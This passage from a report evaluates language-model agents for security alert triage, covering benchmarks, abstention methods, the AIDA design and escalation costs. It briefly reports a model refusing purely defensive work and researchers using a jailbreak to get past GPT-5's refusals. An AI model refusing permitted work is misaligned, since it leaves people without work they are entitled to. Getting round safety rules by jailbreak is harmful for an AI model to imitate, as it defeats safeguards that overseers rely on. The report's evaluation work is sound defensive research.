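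This fault is easy to overlook because an agent that closes alerts when its searches find nothing is usually right. Across the five approaches, investigations that retrieved nothing ended in 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks. If attacks were as rare as they are in practice, the misses would be a tiny fraction of the closures, and a manager who spot-checked a few dozen closed alerts would probably find nothing wrong.

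Empty searches can't explain every miss, though. The five approaches missed attack alerts 602 times, and in 391 of those cases the agent had retrieved some records. The link between empty searches and misses is also only a correlation. A single stray web request may have few related records, which would make searches come back empty and also make the request hard to judge.

Self-review made the verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts when it reviewed its own work, correcting 16 wrong ones and reversing 79 correct ones. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and reversed 132. In both, the review took place in the same running text as the investigation, so the model was mostly rereading its own reasoning. Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without any new record. Its review mainly added false escalations, which rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification's review cut the number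 of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67 and added about 53 false escalations. A buyer who is told that an agent double-checks every verdict therefore has reason to ask the vendor for the error counts before and after the check.

The agents also did not require stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. Closing should require more, because a person reviews an escalated alert but may never see a closed one. The number of searches before the two outcomes differed by no more than about 25% for any approach, and four of the five approaches retrieved fewer useful results before closing. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. This partly repeats the finding about empty searches, since agents that close alerts after finding nothing will have less evidence for those closures. A SOC can still easily measure this difference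 in its own agent's logs.

None of these failures required a novel attack. Directory searches and WordPress scans are routine, and GPT-4.1 could recognise most of them. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five approaches. All five used the same model and search tools, so their results differed mostly because of how the agent investigated. Some of the difference was probably chance, because each approach ran only once on each alert.

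So a SOC that blames every missed attack on novelty may fix the wrong thing. If an agent failed to recognise a new technique, it needs new information about attacks. If it searched the wrong hour and closed the alert, it needs better searches and a stricter rule for closing alerts. Tsegai and colleagues designed their system, AIDA, around that second need. A cruder remedy would be to escalate every alert that any of the five approaches escalates. In this sample, that would catch 88% of the attack alerts but also send analysts 143 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

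### How far these results carry

Tsegai and colleagues compared the five approaches on one recorded scenario, which they chose because it had the fewest alerts of the eight available. Nearly all of its attack alerts came from reconnaissance scans, which intruders use to look for a way in. A scan sets off many alerts at once, so a system can miss some of them and still catch the scan. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the 126 directory-search alerts and 47 of the 94 WordPress alerts, so analysts would have learned of both scans. It escalated only one of the other five attack alerts. Five alerts are far too few to support a conclusion, but an intruder who has gained an administrator's rights may set off only one or two, so each missed alert matters more.

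The sample also allows a shortcut, because two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. An engineer who knew this could catch 98% of the attack alerts, with no false escalations, using a single rule that escalates everything from those two. The agents had no way to know this, so the comparison between them is still fair. But a classifier trained on part of the sample would probably score almost perfectly by learning which rule had fired. It would then send a flood of false escalations to any SOC whose web servers produce such errors all day. It helps to check how well a rule this crude would do before trusting a high score on any test.

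GPT-4.1 was about eighteen months old when the study appeared, and newer models may well search better, so the error rates may be out of date. The same measurements would still work on any agent that logs its searches.

### Other benchmarks of 2026

Other researchers have tested different parts of an investigation. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, built AuditBench from 51 sets of operating-system logs. The model must say whether an attack took place or find a particular step of one. Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, tested threat hunting, where the model gets no alert and searches raw Windows logs for signs of an intruder. SIABench, from Jajodia and colleagues, has 229 questions about 25 incidents and a separate set of 135 alerts to triage. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer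 (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, used the first version of Boss of the SOC, a contest the software company Splunk made public in 2017. The contest's 31 scored questions lead the model through two attacks on a fictional company.

| Benchmark | What the model receives | Models | Result | Does it test unseen attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, Anand and colleagues | Blocks of logs | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 4 Maverick | On public data, all five flagged every attack, and 8% to 80% of harmless blocks | No, it uses documented techniques |
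| Cyber Defense Benchmark, Chona and colleagues | A searchable database of logs, with no alert | Five, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 | The best model found 3.8% of malicious events | No, existing detection rules define the malicious events |
| SIABench, Jajodia and colleagues | Evidence files and questions | Eleven, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 | The best model fully solved 8 of 25 incidents | In part, with 11 exercises newer than the models' training data |
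| Boss of the SOC, Kassianik and colleagues | Searchable logs and questions | Models of mid-2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 | The best model earned 93.9% of points | No, the contest has been public since 2017 |

In triage on AuditBench, the models raised many false alarms and missed few attacks, the opposite of the pattern on ALERT-BENCH. One likely reason is that Anand and colleagues gave the models the logs, so no search could come back empty, though the models and prompts differed too. The perfect catch rate on the public data is weak evidence of skill. A single flagged block anywhere in an attack scenario counted as a catch, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of the 145 harmless blocks, so it would have caught almost any attack. The data also included only five attacks, and catching all five is compatible with missing 45% of such attacks. When the models had to find specific instances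 of lateral movement, where an intruder moves from one machine to another, the best found 7 of 19.

Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models raised. In 18 of them, the models' written reasons relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs". This suggests that an intruder could avoid suspicion by choosing unremarkable names, as the 3CX intruders did when they named a tool after part of Microsoft Defender. AuditBench doesn't include attacks designed to evade language models, so its results don't measure how often that would work.

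The 3.8% result on the Cyber Defense Benchmark measures a much harder task than triage. Chona and colleagues gave each model between 75,000 and 135,000 log records and required it to mark the time of each malicious event. A hunter who finds only one event out of thirty, about 3%, may still have found the intruder. The result is still poor, because the correct answers came from detection rules written in Sigma, a widely used format for sharing them, and software that ran those rules would have found the events the models missed.

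Simbian, the company behind that benchmark, also has a product to sell. SecurityBrief quotes the company as saying that models need outside intelligence from a "sophisticated harness", the software around the model, and that its techniques achieve 95% accuracy in production. That figure is hard to interpret without the base rate and the recall.

On SIABench, Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 82% of the questions in an average incident, but it got every question right in only a third of the incidents. One reason is that later questions depend on earlier ones. For example, a model that fails to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic can't analyse it. Jajodia and colleagues report strong performance on the 135 triage alerts, which were easier to handle. But 41% of those alerts were real, and each came with the network traffic needed to judge it, which an agent in a SOC would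 first have to find.

### Models of mid-2026

Kassianik and colleagues report much higher scores. Besides the 93.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, earned 92.1% and 91.4% of the points, and Claude Fable 5 earned 88.4%. The researchers then asked the same questions again without giving the models the logs or any other tool. Opus 4.8 still earned 50.0% and Sol 50.5%, which suggests that these models had seen the contest's answers in training. When the researchers also supplied the answers to earlier questions, both models scored above 74%, still without the logs.

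Fable 5 and Terra earned only 14.6% and 18.4% without tools, so most of their points with tools probably came from investigation. This is fair evidence that mid-2026 models can search logs well when they know what to look for. It doesn't show that they can triage, because every question assumed that an attack had taken place, and the contest included no harmless alerts for a model to close. For 23 of the 31 questions, the model also received the answers to earlier questions.

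Searching more didn't reliably help these models. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash, its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%. Opus 4.8 earned the highest score with 603 tool calls over the whole test, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made more than 4,400 even under the lower limit.

A model can also refuse to do the work. Fable 5 refused in 5 of its 93 attempts at the contest, although the task was purely defensive. Jajodia and colleagues had similar trouble with GPT-5 and used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety rules, to make it finish. A SOC shouldn't do that with a live system, so in its own test it should count a refusal as a failure and check where the alert goes afterwards.

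A model's score can change under the same name. Kassianik and colleagues ran the GPT-5.6 models again after OpenAI had verified their account, and Sol fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. Terra and a smaller version, Luna, fell by similar amounts. The researchers don't claim that verification caused the drop, since the date and the provider's systems may also have changed. A SOC that buys its model as an online service could see similar changes, so it should rerun its test regularly.

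### The missing test of new attacks

Of these benchmarks, only SIABench includes exercises newer than the models tested. Jajodia and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o seven network-traffic exercises published after the models' training data ended. Claude answered 60% of the questions and GPT-4o 37%, compared with 69% and 51% on the older network exercises. On four later exercises, three of them rated easy, GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions. Jajodia and colleagues take Claude's continued lead over GPT-4o as a sign that memorised answers had little influence on the main scores. But both models did worse on the new exercises, which could mean that they had memorised some of the old answers or that the new exercises were harder.

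Although the seven exercises are new, most cover familiar attacks, such as guessing passwords or planting a malicious WordPress plugin. The closest to a real test of novelty involves a flaw in the web language PHP that became public in June 2024, after both models' training data ended. Claude answered eight of the nine questions in that exercise and GPT-4o answered five. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one exercise, and the questions indicated what to look for.

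To learn how its agent handles a novel attack, a SOC will have to stage one. A red team can build an attack that departs from published techniques, run it on the SOC's own network and leave the resulting alerts among the thousands that arrive on an ordinary day. The team should keep the details private and change the attack each time. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of research on agents and security, warns that developers can overfit to the fixed formats and narrow success criteria of static tests. A staged attack that triggers no alert is also useful, because it exposes a gap in detection.

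## Make the system hand over what it does not know

A staged attack tests how a system handles one unfamiliar case, but in daily use the system must detect such cases itself and pass them to a person instead of deciding them. Researchers call this abstention, rejection or deferral. To abstain at the right times, a system needs a signal that separates the cases it can decide from those it can't. The most convenient signal is its own confidence, but this is often misleading.

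### Why a classifier can be confident about anything

A SOC could let its classifier close alerts it scores as at least 99% likely to be harmless, and send analysts those that score near 50%. This works for borderline alerts, which share some features with past attacks and others with normal activity, but not for alerts that resemble neither, because the probabilities of "harmless" and "malicious" must add up to 100% even when an alert fits neither class well.

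Many classifiers also assign higher confidence to cases further from the boundary between the classes, as with the stolen backup account and its 40,000 logins.

*MAD-OOD* (Ige, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a method would rate a randomly chosen malware file from a new family as stranger than one from a known family. Guessing would score 50%. The classifier's own confidence scored 61%, and the paper's method, which measures distance from the known families, scored 91%. It is plausible that distance works better than confidence, but the exact numbers are questionable. The same value, 0.940, appears as a false-positive rate in one table and a true-positive rate in another, and the training data seems to have included samples from the supposedly unseen families.

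### Comparing a case with past ones

Conformal evaluation checks a classifier's verdict by measuring how unusual the case is compared with past cases that have the same verdict. Jordaney and colleagues introduced it for malware in 2017 with a system called Transcend. In *Transcending TRANSCEND* (2020), Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues explained why the method works and built a faster version, Transcendent.

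Suppose a classifier has labelled a login harmless. The check has four steps:

1. **Measure strangeness.** Engineers choose a formula that gives a higher score *α* to cases less like past ones. It might be the average distance from the login to the ten most similar harmless logins in the training data.
2. **Score a calibration set.** The engineers kept 200 harmless logins out of training, and they score each of these with the same formula.
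3. **Compute the p-value.** This is the share of calibration samples that are at least as strange as the new case:

   *p* = (number of calibration samples with *α* ≥ *α*_new) / (number of calibration samples)

If 3 of the 200 are at least as strange as the new login, *p* = 3/200 = 0.015.
4. **The software compares *p* with the threshold for that class.** If the threshold for "harmless" is 0.05, *p* is below it, so the software withholds the verdict and sends the case to a person.

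The p-value means only that 1.5% of ordinary harmless logins look this odd or odder. It is not the chance that the login is an attack. The check also creates work for analysts even when nothing new is happening. With a threshold of 0.05, about 5% of ordinary harmless alerts will fall below it, so a classifier that would otherwise close 1,000 alerts a day will send about 50 of them to analysts. The size of the calibration set limits how fine the threshold can be. With 200 samples, *p* moves in steps of 0.005, so a threshold of 0.001 would catch only cases stranger than every calibration sample.

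Each class has its own threshold because attacks and harmless activity vary by different amounts. In triage, the threshold for "harmless" matters most, since an alert that the classifier labels as an attack goes to a person anyway.

Conformal evaluation also separates two quantities that a single probability combines. Credibility is the p-value for the predicted class, and confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class. Suppose the login has a p-value of 0.015 as a harmless login and 0 as an attack, because it is stranger than every attack in the calibration set. The classifier then labels it harmless with 100% confidence but 1.5% credibility, which means the login fits the harmless class badly and the attack class even worse.

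### The measure of strangeness decides what the check can see

For their main test, Barbero and colleagues used a classifier that draws a straight boundary between malicious and harmless apps. They counted an app as strange if it lay close to that boundary. By that measure, an app far beyond the training data isn't strange. The stolen backup account would get a p-value near 1, and the software would close the alert. Measuring the distance from similar past cases would catch it, and so would measuring the distance from the centre of the class, which Barbero and colleagues list as another option.

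This matters to anyone buying a product that advertises conformal methods, because the p-value only ranks the score it is given. In a test on Windows malware, Barbero and colleagues used the classifier's own output probability as the score, and the p-values still did better than thresholds set directly on the probability. Ranking a score can't add information to it, so the improvement must have come from where the thresholds were set.

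*Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts with Uncertainty* (2025) uses a different measure, the uncertainty of a group of neural networks that classify the same file. In its test on packed malware, which hides its code by compressing or encrypting it, the classifier's F1 score fell to 72 out of 100. Separately trained networks often disagree where they had little training data, so their disagreement can reveal an unfamiliar file that each network alone would score with confidence, although they can also all make the same mistake.

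### What the 2020 results established

Barbero and colleagues trained and calibrated their system on Android apps from 2014, then tested it month by month on apps from the next four years. The full dataset had 232,848 harmless apps and 26,387 malicious ones. The classifier was worse than guessing within a year when it had to judge every app. Allowing abstention let two versions of the system keep F1 above 0.8 for two years on the apps they still judged.

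Over the four years, the simplest version, which used one calibration set, raised average F1 from 0.44 to 0.76. A version that split the data ten ways and took a majority vote raised it from 0.48 to 0.95. Abstaining on low probabilities instead had almost no effect, and with a single calibration set it lowered F1 slightly, from 0.41 to 0.39. Probabilities worked much better on a collection of PDF files that changed little over time. They are a reasonable signal when the data is stable, but a SOC has the least need for one then.

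The system withheld a verdict on about 26 apps a day. Barbero and colleagues compare this with Miller and colleagues' estimate that an average company could label 80 samples a day. Barbero's team had tuned the thresholds to withhold less than 15% of verdicts, but the share rose each year as the apps changed. They recommend treating such a rise as a sign that the classifier needs retraining.

In two versions, the withheld verdicts had an F1 of zero, which means the classifier would have missed all the malware among the withheld apps. Barbero and colleagues conclude that every withheld verdict would have been wrong, but F1 does not count harmless apps that a classifier correctly passes. The score therefore doesn't show how many harmless apps people would have inspected unnecessarily.

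These were also files rather than SOC alerts. About a tenth of the files were malicious, and a far smaller share of SOC alerts are real. *FIRCE* (2026) pairs conformal evaluation with intrusion response, which is closer to a SOC's work, but the evidence for abstention still comes mostly from malware.

### Training a model to abstain

Conformal evaluation adds abstention to an already trained classifier. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a neural network to choose "harmless", "malware" or "reject" (abstain) for each Android app. Training adjusts the network towards choices that earn more points.

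The network gains points for a correct verdict and loses the same number for a wrong one. Malicious apps are worth ten times as many points as benign ones, because they made up about a tenth of the apps, and more recent apps are also worth more. If the network rejects an app instead of giving a verdict, it loses ten times the points that a correct verdict would have gained, or gains a tenth of the points that a wrong verdict would have lost. For a malicious app worth 10 points, rejection either loses 100 points or gains 1, apart from a small fixed penalty.

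Under this scheme, reversing a doubtful verdict always scores better than rejecting the app. When rejection would gain 1 point, reversal gains 10, and when rejection would lose 100, reversal loses only 10. A network that had learned the scheme perfectly would therefore never abstain. How often the real network abstained depended on quirks of training and on the data. It rejected about 45 apps a month in one setting and 655 in another. Without these rewards for rejection, it rejected none.

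McFadden and colleagues compared it with other classifiers that could reject the same number of apps. It scored higher in 11 of 12 settings, by an average of 19 points out of 100. Most of that lead comes from tests on a compact set of app features, where the other classifiers did very badly. On the richer, more widely used set, it scored between 2 points lower and 8 points higher than the others.

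A more useful comparison is with the same network trained without the "reject" option, which simply set aside its least certain verdicts at the end of each month. These results are for the richer feature set:

| Apps tested | Learned rejection | Setting aside the least certain |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 67.4, rejecting 53 a month | 62.9, rejecting 50 a month |
| 2015–2018 | 61.1, rejecting 242 a month | 61.3, rejecting 200 a month |

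Learned rejection helped on the newer apps and made no real difference on the older ones. McFadden and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the gap may be due to chance. Learned rejection still has a practical advantage in a SOC because it decides as each case arrives instead of waiting for the end of the month.

### Noticing that everything has shifted

Abstention works on one case at a time. A drift detector compares batches and signals when recent data no longer looks like older data, so engineers know when to retrain the model. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tested three such detectors on 23,190 Android malware samples from five families.

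The detector that generally did best, a one-class support vector machine, learns the region that holds most of a batch of 50 samples. It then compares the ratio of samples outside that region to samples inside it for this batch and the next. For example, the ratio is 0.11 if 5 of the first 50 samples fall outside (5 to 45), and it rises to 0.39 if 14 of the next 50 do (14 to 36). If the ratio changes by more than a set threshold, the detector reports drift, and engineers retrain both the classifier and the detector.

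With all three detectors, retraining only after detecting drift was nearly as accurate as retraining on every batch and required far fewer new models. But Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned their classifiers on the test data, and they describe the results as an upper bound. The classifiers also only had to tell malware families apart, not distinguish malware from harmless software.

The detector needs no labels, but each batch held samples from a single, already identified family. A SOC would have to run it on a mixed stream, where a small drifting family could go unnoticed among the other samples. The comparison of rule sets by Kalný and colleagues also did not reveal drift in every family, so the absence of a drift alert doesn't prove that a classifier is still accurate.

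Detecting drift helps only if the model is then retrained on accurate labels. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, a system that updates itself using its own predictions as labels. It performed well until the last four months of a two-year test, then deteriorated as it trained on its own wrong labels. Other work tries to reduce the amount of data needed for retraining. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage with Semantic Consistency* (2026) describes *MADAR* as mixing typical old samples with unusual ones so that a model can learn new malware without retraining on everything.

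### Signals from a language-model agent

An agent's written investigation has no fixed list of numbers to compare with a calibration set. Operators can instead ask the agent how confident it is, run it several times and look for disagreement between runs, or set rules for the evidence it needs before closing an alert.

Stated confidence is the easiest of these to get and probably the weakest. Tsegai and colleagues published an example in which an agent judged seven ordinary email logins to be an attack, with 0.95 confidence. One example can't show how often such figures are misleading, but a SOC can find out by grouping past verdicts by stated confidence and checking what share of each group was right. Even if confidence matched accuracy on past alerts, it might not on new kinds of alert, which are missing from the record.

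Running a system several times on the same alert costs more but shows whether its verdicts agree. If two of three runs result in a verdict to close an alert and the third in a verdict to escalate it, the disagreement is a reason to involve a person. Self-Consistency, one of the five approaches in ALERT-BENCH, discarded this information by taking the majority verdict. The five approaches disagreed with one another on 167 of the 225 attack alerts (74%) but on only 143 of the 1,022 harmless ones (14%), which suggests that disagreement could be a useful sign of an attack. Repeated runs of one method would probably disagree less than these five different methods did.

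Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because every run uses the same model and search tools. All five approaches closed 26 of the attack alerts. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) describes MAGMA, a more elaborate system for malware that has several agents examine a file and measures the confidence and instability of their reasoning. Any such measure can still miss an error that all the agents share.

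Ordinary code outside the model can enforce rules on evidence without relying on the model's opinion of its own work. For example, it could refuse to close a login alert unless the agent has retrieved the account's recent activity, the log source was working at the time, and the verdict cites at least one record that supports a harmless explanation. If any condition fails, the code marks the alert "unresolved" and sends it to a person. These rules would have blocked many of the wrong closures that followed empty searches. The code can't determine whether a cited record supports the verdict, so a second reader is still useful.

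### How AIDA reaches a verdict

Tsegai and colleagues built AIDA to combine rules on evidence with an independent check. It divides the investigation among three language-model agents and one ordinary program, which share a log of the case that they can add to but not edit. An alert goes through these steps:

1. The **Strategist** reads the alert and requests up to five searches.
2. The **Executor**, a program without a language model, runs each search and records whether it returned records, returned nothing or failed.
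3. The Strategist commits to a proposed verdict and cites the entries that support it. An empty search counts as an open gap unless it supports a harmless explanation.
4. The **Adversary** receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that specific evidence is missing.
5. The **Judge** weighs the verdict and the objection against the evidence. It either decides or names what is missing and orders another round, up to a limit of three.

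The Adversary doesn't see the Strategist's reasoning because agents that reviewed their own work in the same running text had mostly made it worse. The Judge must have concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate a case, and either evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete investigation to close it.

The seven email logins, for example, came from one internal address within three minutes, and the Strategist concluded that a script was using a stolen account. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins and no outside address, and that an email program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

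The reasoning is less reassuring than the result because nobody confirmed that an email program made those logins. An intruder with the right password on an internal machine could leave the same records. The Judge's written instructions allow it to close an alert that contains no sign of an attacker's tools, scanning or abnormal behaviour. The 3CX intruders' first login with stolen credentials might well have met that condition.

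AIDA's Judge must also choose between "attack" and "harmless" in the last round, even when there is neither concrete evidence of an attack nor good evidence of a harmless cause. A SOC that adopts this design should add "unresolved" as a third outcome, so that the analyst who receives such a case knows the evidence was inconclusive.

### What AIDA achieved, and which part achieved it

On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), while the best of the five earlier approaches, Direct-Prompt, missed 40.4%. AIDA sent 230 alerts to analysts, an investigation load of 18.4%, and 12 of them were false escalations. The load is high mainly because 18% of the alerts in this test were real attacks. Each alert cost about 11 cents and took 13 seconds on average.

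If the same error rates held where one alert in 10,000 is real, AIDA would send analysts about ten real cases and 1,170 false ones for every 100,000 alerts. Analysts would do about a thousand more investigations than with Direct-Prompt and receive four more real cases. Both systems' false-escalation rates are based on very few errors, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

The gain also came almost entirely from the two common kinds of scan, where AIDA caught 217 of 220 alerts. It caught one of the other five attack alerts, the same number as Direct-Prompt.

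Tsegai and colleagues removed parts of AIDA in turn and tested each version on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from attacks. The counts follow from their published rates.

| Version | Attack alerts missed, of 54 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 246 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, no Judge | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge, no Adversary | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
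| Full AIDA | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

Removing the Judge was the only change that made a statistically clear difference, because the Adversary then made the final decision and escalated too much. The test couldn't show whether the Adversary helps at all, but including it more than doubled the cost.

The Strategist alone missed no more attacks than the full system, at less than a fifth of the cost. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing an alert that the Strategist would have escalated. It never caught an attack that the Strategist had missed. The challenge and judgement stages therefore reduced false escalations from 43 to 12, while the fall in missed attacks came from the first stage.

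The Strategist's instructions may account for much of that fall. Tsegai and colleagues told it to try other searches when one finds nothing, and to escalate if the alert itself shows traces of an attack tool, even when searches find little else. They also told it that in a scan the alert is often the only evidence. The advice is sound, but it suits a test in which nearly every attack alert came from a scan, and they had refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording. A SOC could try better instructions and evidence rules on a single agent before paying for three.

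With GPT-4.1, every investigation ended in the first round, so the provision for further rounds went untested. The Adversary's ratings of its own objections didn't help identify the missed attacks either. The Adversary rated the strength of its objection at 0.2 or lower in every case where the Judge kept the Strategist's verdict, including all seven missed attacks.

A second recorded scenario gives some evidence that the results apply beyond the first. It had fewer attacks among its 337 alerts, but they were more varied and included password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and escalated two harmless ones. The alert it missed was about a web address that appeared only once in a scan. The Strategist searched for that address and found only the original alert, and both reviewers accepted the closure.

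Changing the model mattered more than changing the design. With Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, AIDA scored an F1 of 0.952 on the 300 alerts, matching its score with GPT-4.1. With Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, it scored 0.098.

### Strange, malicious and neither

A low p-value means that a case is unusual, not that it is an attack. The first logins from the new Hanoi office, for example, would have low p-values. An analyst who learns from experience that most such cases are harmless may start to close them quickly. It helps to label these cases "unfamiliar" instead of "suspicious" and to show which feature was unusual.

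The opposite problem is an attack that looks normal. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family whose recorded features match those of harmless apps. Its p-value would be high, and the classifier would pass it without warning. In ALERT-BENCH, three of AIDA's seven missed alerts also came from log lines that matched harmless ones in everything but the time and a process number, so no threshold could separate them. The system needs other evidence, such as a record of what the program did next or a call to the account's owner.

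Harmless novelty can also arrive all at once. After the merger that brings in 600 staff, all their logins may fall below the threshold on the same morning. The software can group the logins and send one question to the IT staff who ran the migration, instead of sending analysts 600 cases. Once the IT staff confirm that the migration explains the logins, engineers can compare each login with the other 599 rather than with last year's. A stolen account among them may then stand out, but only if the intruder's login differs from the others in something the system records.

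## Set the escalation threshold by the time analysts have

A low p-value, a disagreement between runs or a failed evidence check can each mark an alert as doubtful, but the SOC still has to decide how much doubt justifies an analyst's time. It can start by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of a missed attack. This usually leads to far more reviews than the staff can do, so in practice the SOC sets the threshold by the hours its analysts have.

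### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the probability that an alert comes from an attack, *d* the chance that an analyst who reviews it will recognise the attack, *M* the cost of a missed attack and *C* the cost of the review. If the software closes the alert, the expected loss is *pM*. If it escalates the alert, the SOC pays *C* and still loses *M* whenever the analyst misses the attack, so the expected loss is *C* + *p*(1 − *d*)*M*. Escalation is cheaper when

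*p* × *d* × *M* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*dM*).

If a review costs $60, a missed attack costs $200,000, and a review has a 0.8 chance of catching the attack, an alert is worth escalating when its probability of being an attack is above 60/160,000, or about 1 in 2,700. An alert that is 99.9% likely to be harmless would still deserve a review.

The $60 is realistic for a fairly long review of 40 minutes at $90 an hour. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) uses US wage data from May 2025 to put the full hourly cost of an analyst, including benefits and payroll taxes, at $59 for a junior, $78 for a mid-level and $101 for a senior one. It assumes that a low-severity alert takes 10 minutes of work, a medium one 30 and a high one 60. The researchers found no standard way to measure the effort, so they estimated these times themselves, and senior practitioners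 checked them.

The $200,000 figure is much less certain. It should be the average loss from closing one attack-related alert. That loss is probably far below the cost of a breach, since many scans come to nothing and a real intrusion often sets off other alerts. A loss of $10,000 would raise the threshold to 1 in 133, and a loss of $1 million would lower it to about 1 in 13,000.

Whether automation saves money also depends on the cost of a miss. Casoria and colleagues calculate a deployment's break-even rate of undetected misses by subtracting the daily share of set-up costs from the daily saving, then dividing by the cost of a miss. Their reference SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, and by their figures the 208 that reach analysts take about $4,800 of analyst time. Suppose software saves 40% of that amount and the daily share of set-up costs equals 10% of it. The SOC would gain about $1,450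 a day, and one extra $200,000 miss every four and a half months would cancel the gain. Most of the configurations they simulated lost money even with the miss rate set to zero.

A threshold of 1 in 2,700 also requires more precision than most scores have. By the 3/*n* rule, a SOC would have to check about 8,000 alerts of one kind and find no attack among them to be 95% confident that such alerts fall below the threshold. The checks would cost $480,000 at $60 each, and no such record exists for a kind of alert that first arrived last week.

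### Why cost alone sends too much to people

Suppose a company receives 4,000 alerts a day, close to the mean in the Crogl survey, and four of them come from real attacks. The average alert then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, which is above the threshold. Under the cost rule, the software therefore sends an alert to a person unless it has good evidence that the alert is less likely than average to be real.

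Reviewing all 4,000 alerts a day would cost $240,000 and avert an expected $640,000 in losses, but at 40 minutes each, the reviews would take 2,667 hours, which is a day's work for 333 people. Assuming a lower cost per miss doesn't help much, because the average alert stays above the threshold at any cost over $75,000.

When analysts don't have time for every worthwhile review, the SOC has to rank them. If a review takes *t* hours, its value per hour is *pdM*/*t*, and analysts avert the most expected loss by starting with the highest value per hour and working down until the shift ends. Suppose one alert has a 2% chance of being an attack, a miss would cost $50,000, and the review takes an hour. Another has a 0.5% chance, a miss would cost $200,000, and the review takes 15 minutes. If *d* is 0.8, each review averts an expected loss of $800. The second alert should come first because its review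 takes a quarter of the time, even though it is less likely to be an attack.

The threshold then becomes the value of the last case analysts had time for. This gives a manager a better argument for more staff than a count of unread alerts. If investigating the best case left at the end of a shift would have prevented $900 in losses per hour, another analyst hour at $90 would have returned ten times its cost, provided the estimates behind the ranking are roughly right.

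### What one good result would mean at 4,000 alerts a day

AIDA, the system in which a second agent challenges each verdict, wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or about 1.2%, and caught 96.9% of the attack-related ones. Applied to 3,996 harmless alerts and four real ones, those rates give:

- 47 false escalations and about four real cases a day;
- roughly 51 cases in all, of which about 8% are real;
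- 34 hours of work, if each case takes 40 minutes.

That is far less than 2,667 hours, but it would take up nearly all the time a typical SOC has for alerts. Ten staff cover about two positions around the clock, or 48 hours a day. If they spend 80% of that time on alerts, they have about 38 hours for 34 hours of work.

Twelve errors are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the rate on such alerts is about 0.7% to 2.0%, or 20 to 57 hours of work a day. At the top of that range, the ten-person SOC would fall further behind every day. In AIDA's second scenario, two of 317 harmless alerts (0.6%) went to analysts, a rate that would produce 29 cases and 19 hours of work a day.

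These rates may not hold at other workplaces. In the main test, three detection rules produced 981 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, and the most common of these alerts recorded a successful email login. Tsegai and colleagues say the system still needs testing on logs from independent SOCs, with other detection rules and other normal activity.

An anomaly detector moved to a new organisation can do worse than chance. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) trained two detectors on alerts from an Indonesian telecommunications company, then ran them unchanged on 237,783 alerts from a government health agency. Of the alerts that the detectors ranked highest, 61% and 63% were real threats, compared with the 66% that picking at random would have given. Much of the failure came from the data format. The agency used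 a different SIEM, and the researchers had to put a credibility score in a field that originally recorded the direction of traffic. Many companies that switch products or share a detector between subsidiaries would have the same problem.

Published rates may not measure the same thing. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) reports a false-positive rate of 14.2% for its team of language-model agents. If that is the share of harmless alerts the agents escalate, the company with 4,000 alerts would get 567 false escalations a day, or 378 hours of work. But the paper defines the rate as "computed on non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth", which, taken literally, describes alerts the agents wrongly closed. A buyer needs the four raw counts: attacks caught, attacks missed, harmless alerts escalated and harmless alerts closed.

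### Fewer alerts, longer cases

A tool that removes 90% of a SOC's alerts may remove much less than 90% of its analysts' work. Suppose a SOC gets 900 easy alerts a day that take 3 minutes each and 100 hard ones that take 40 minutes each. Removing all the easy alerts would cut the analysts' work from 6,700 minutes a day to 4,000, or by about 40%.

| | Before | After software closes every easy alert | Change |
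|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts for analysts | 1,000 | 100 | −90% |
| Minutes of work | 6,700 | 4,000 | −40% |
| Mean minutes per alert | 6.7 | 40 | about six times as long |

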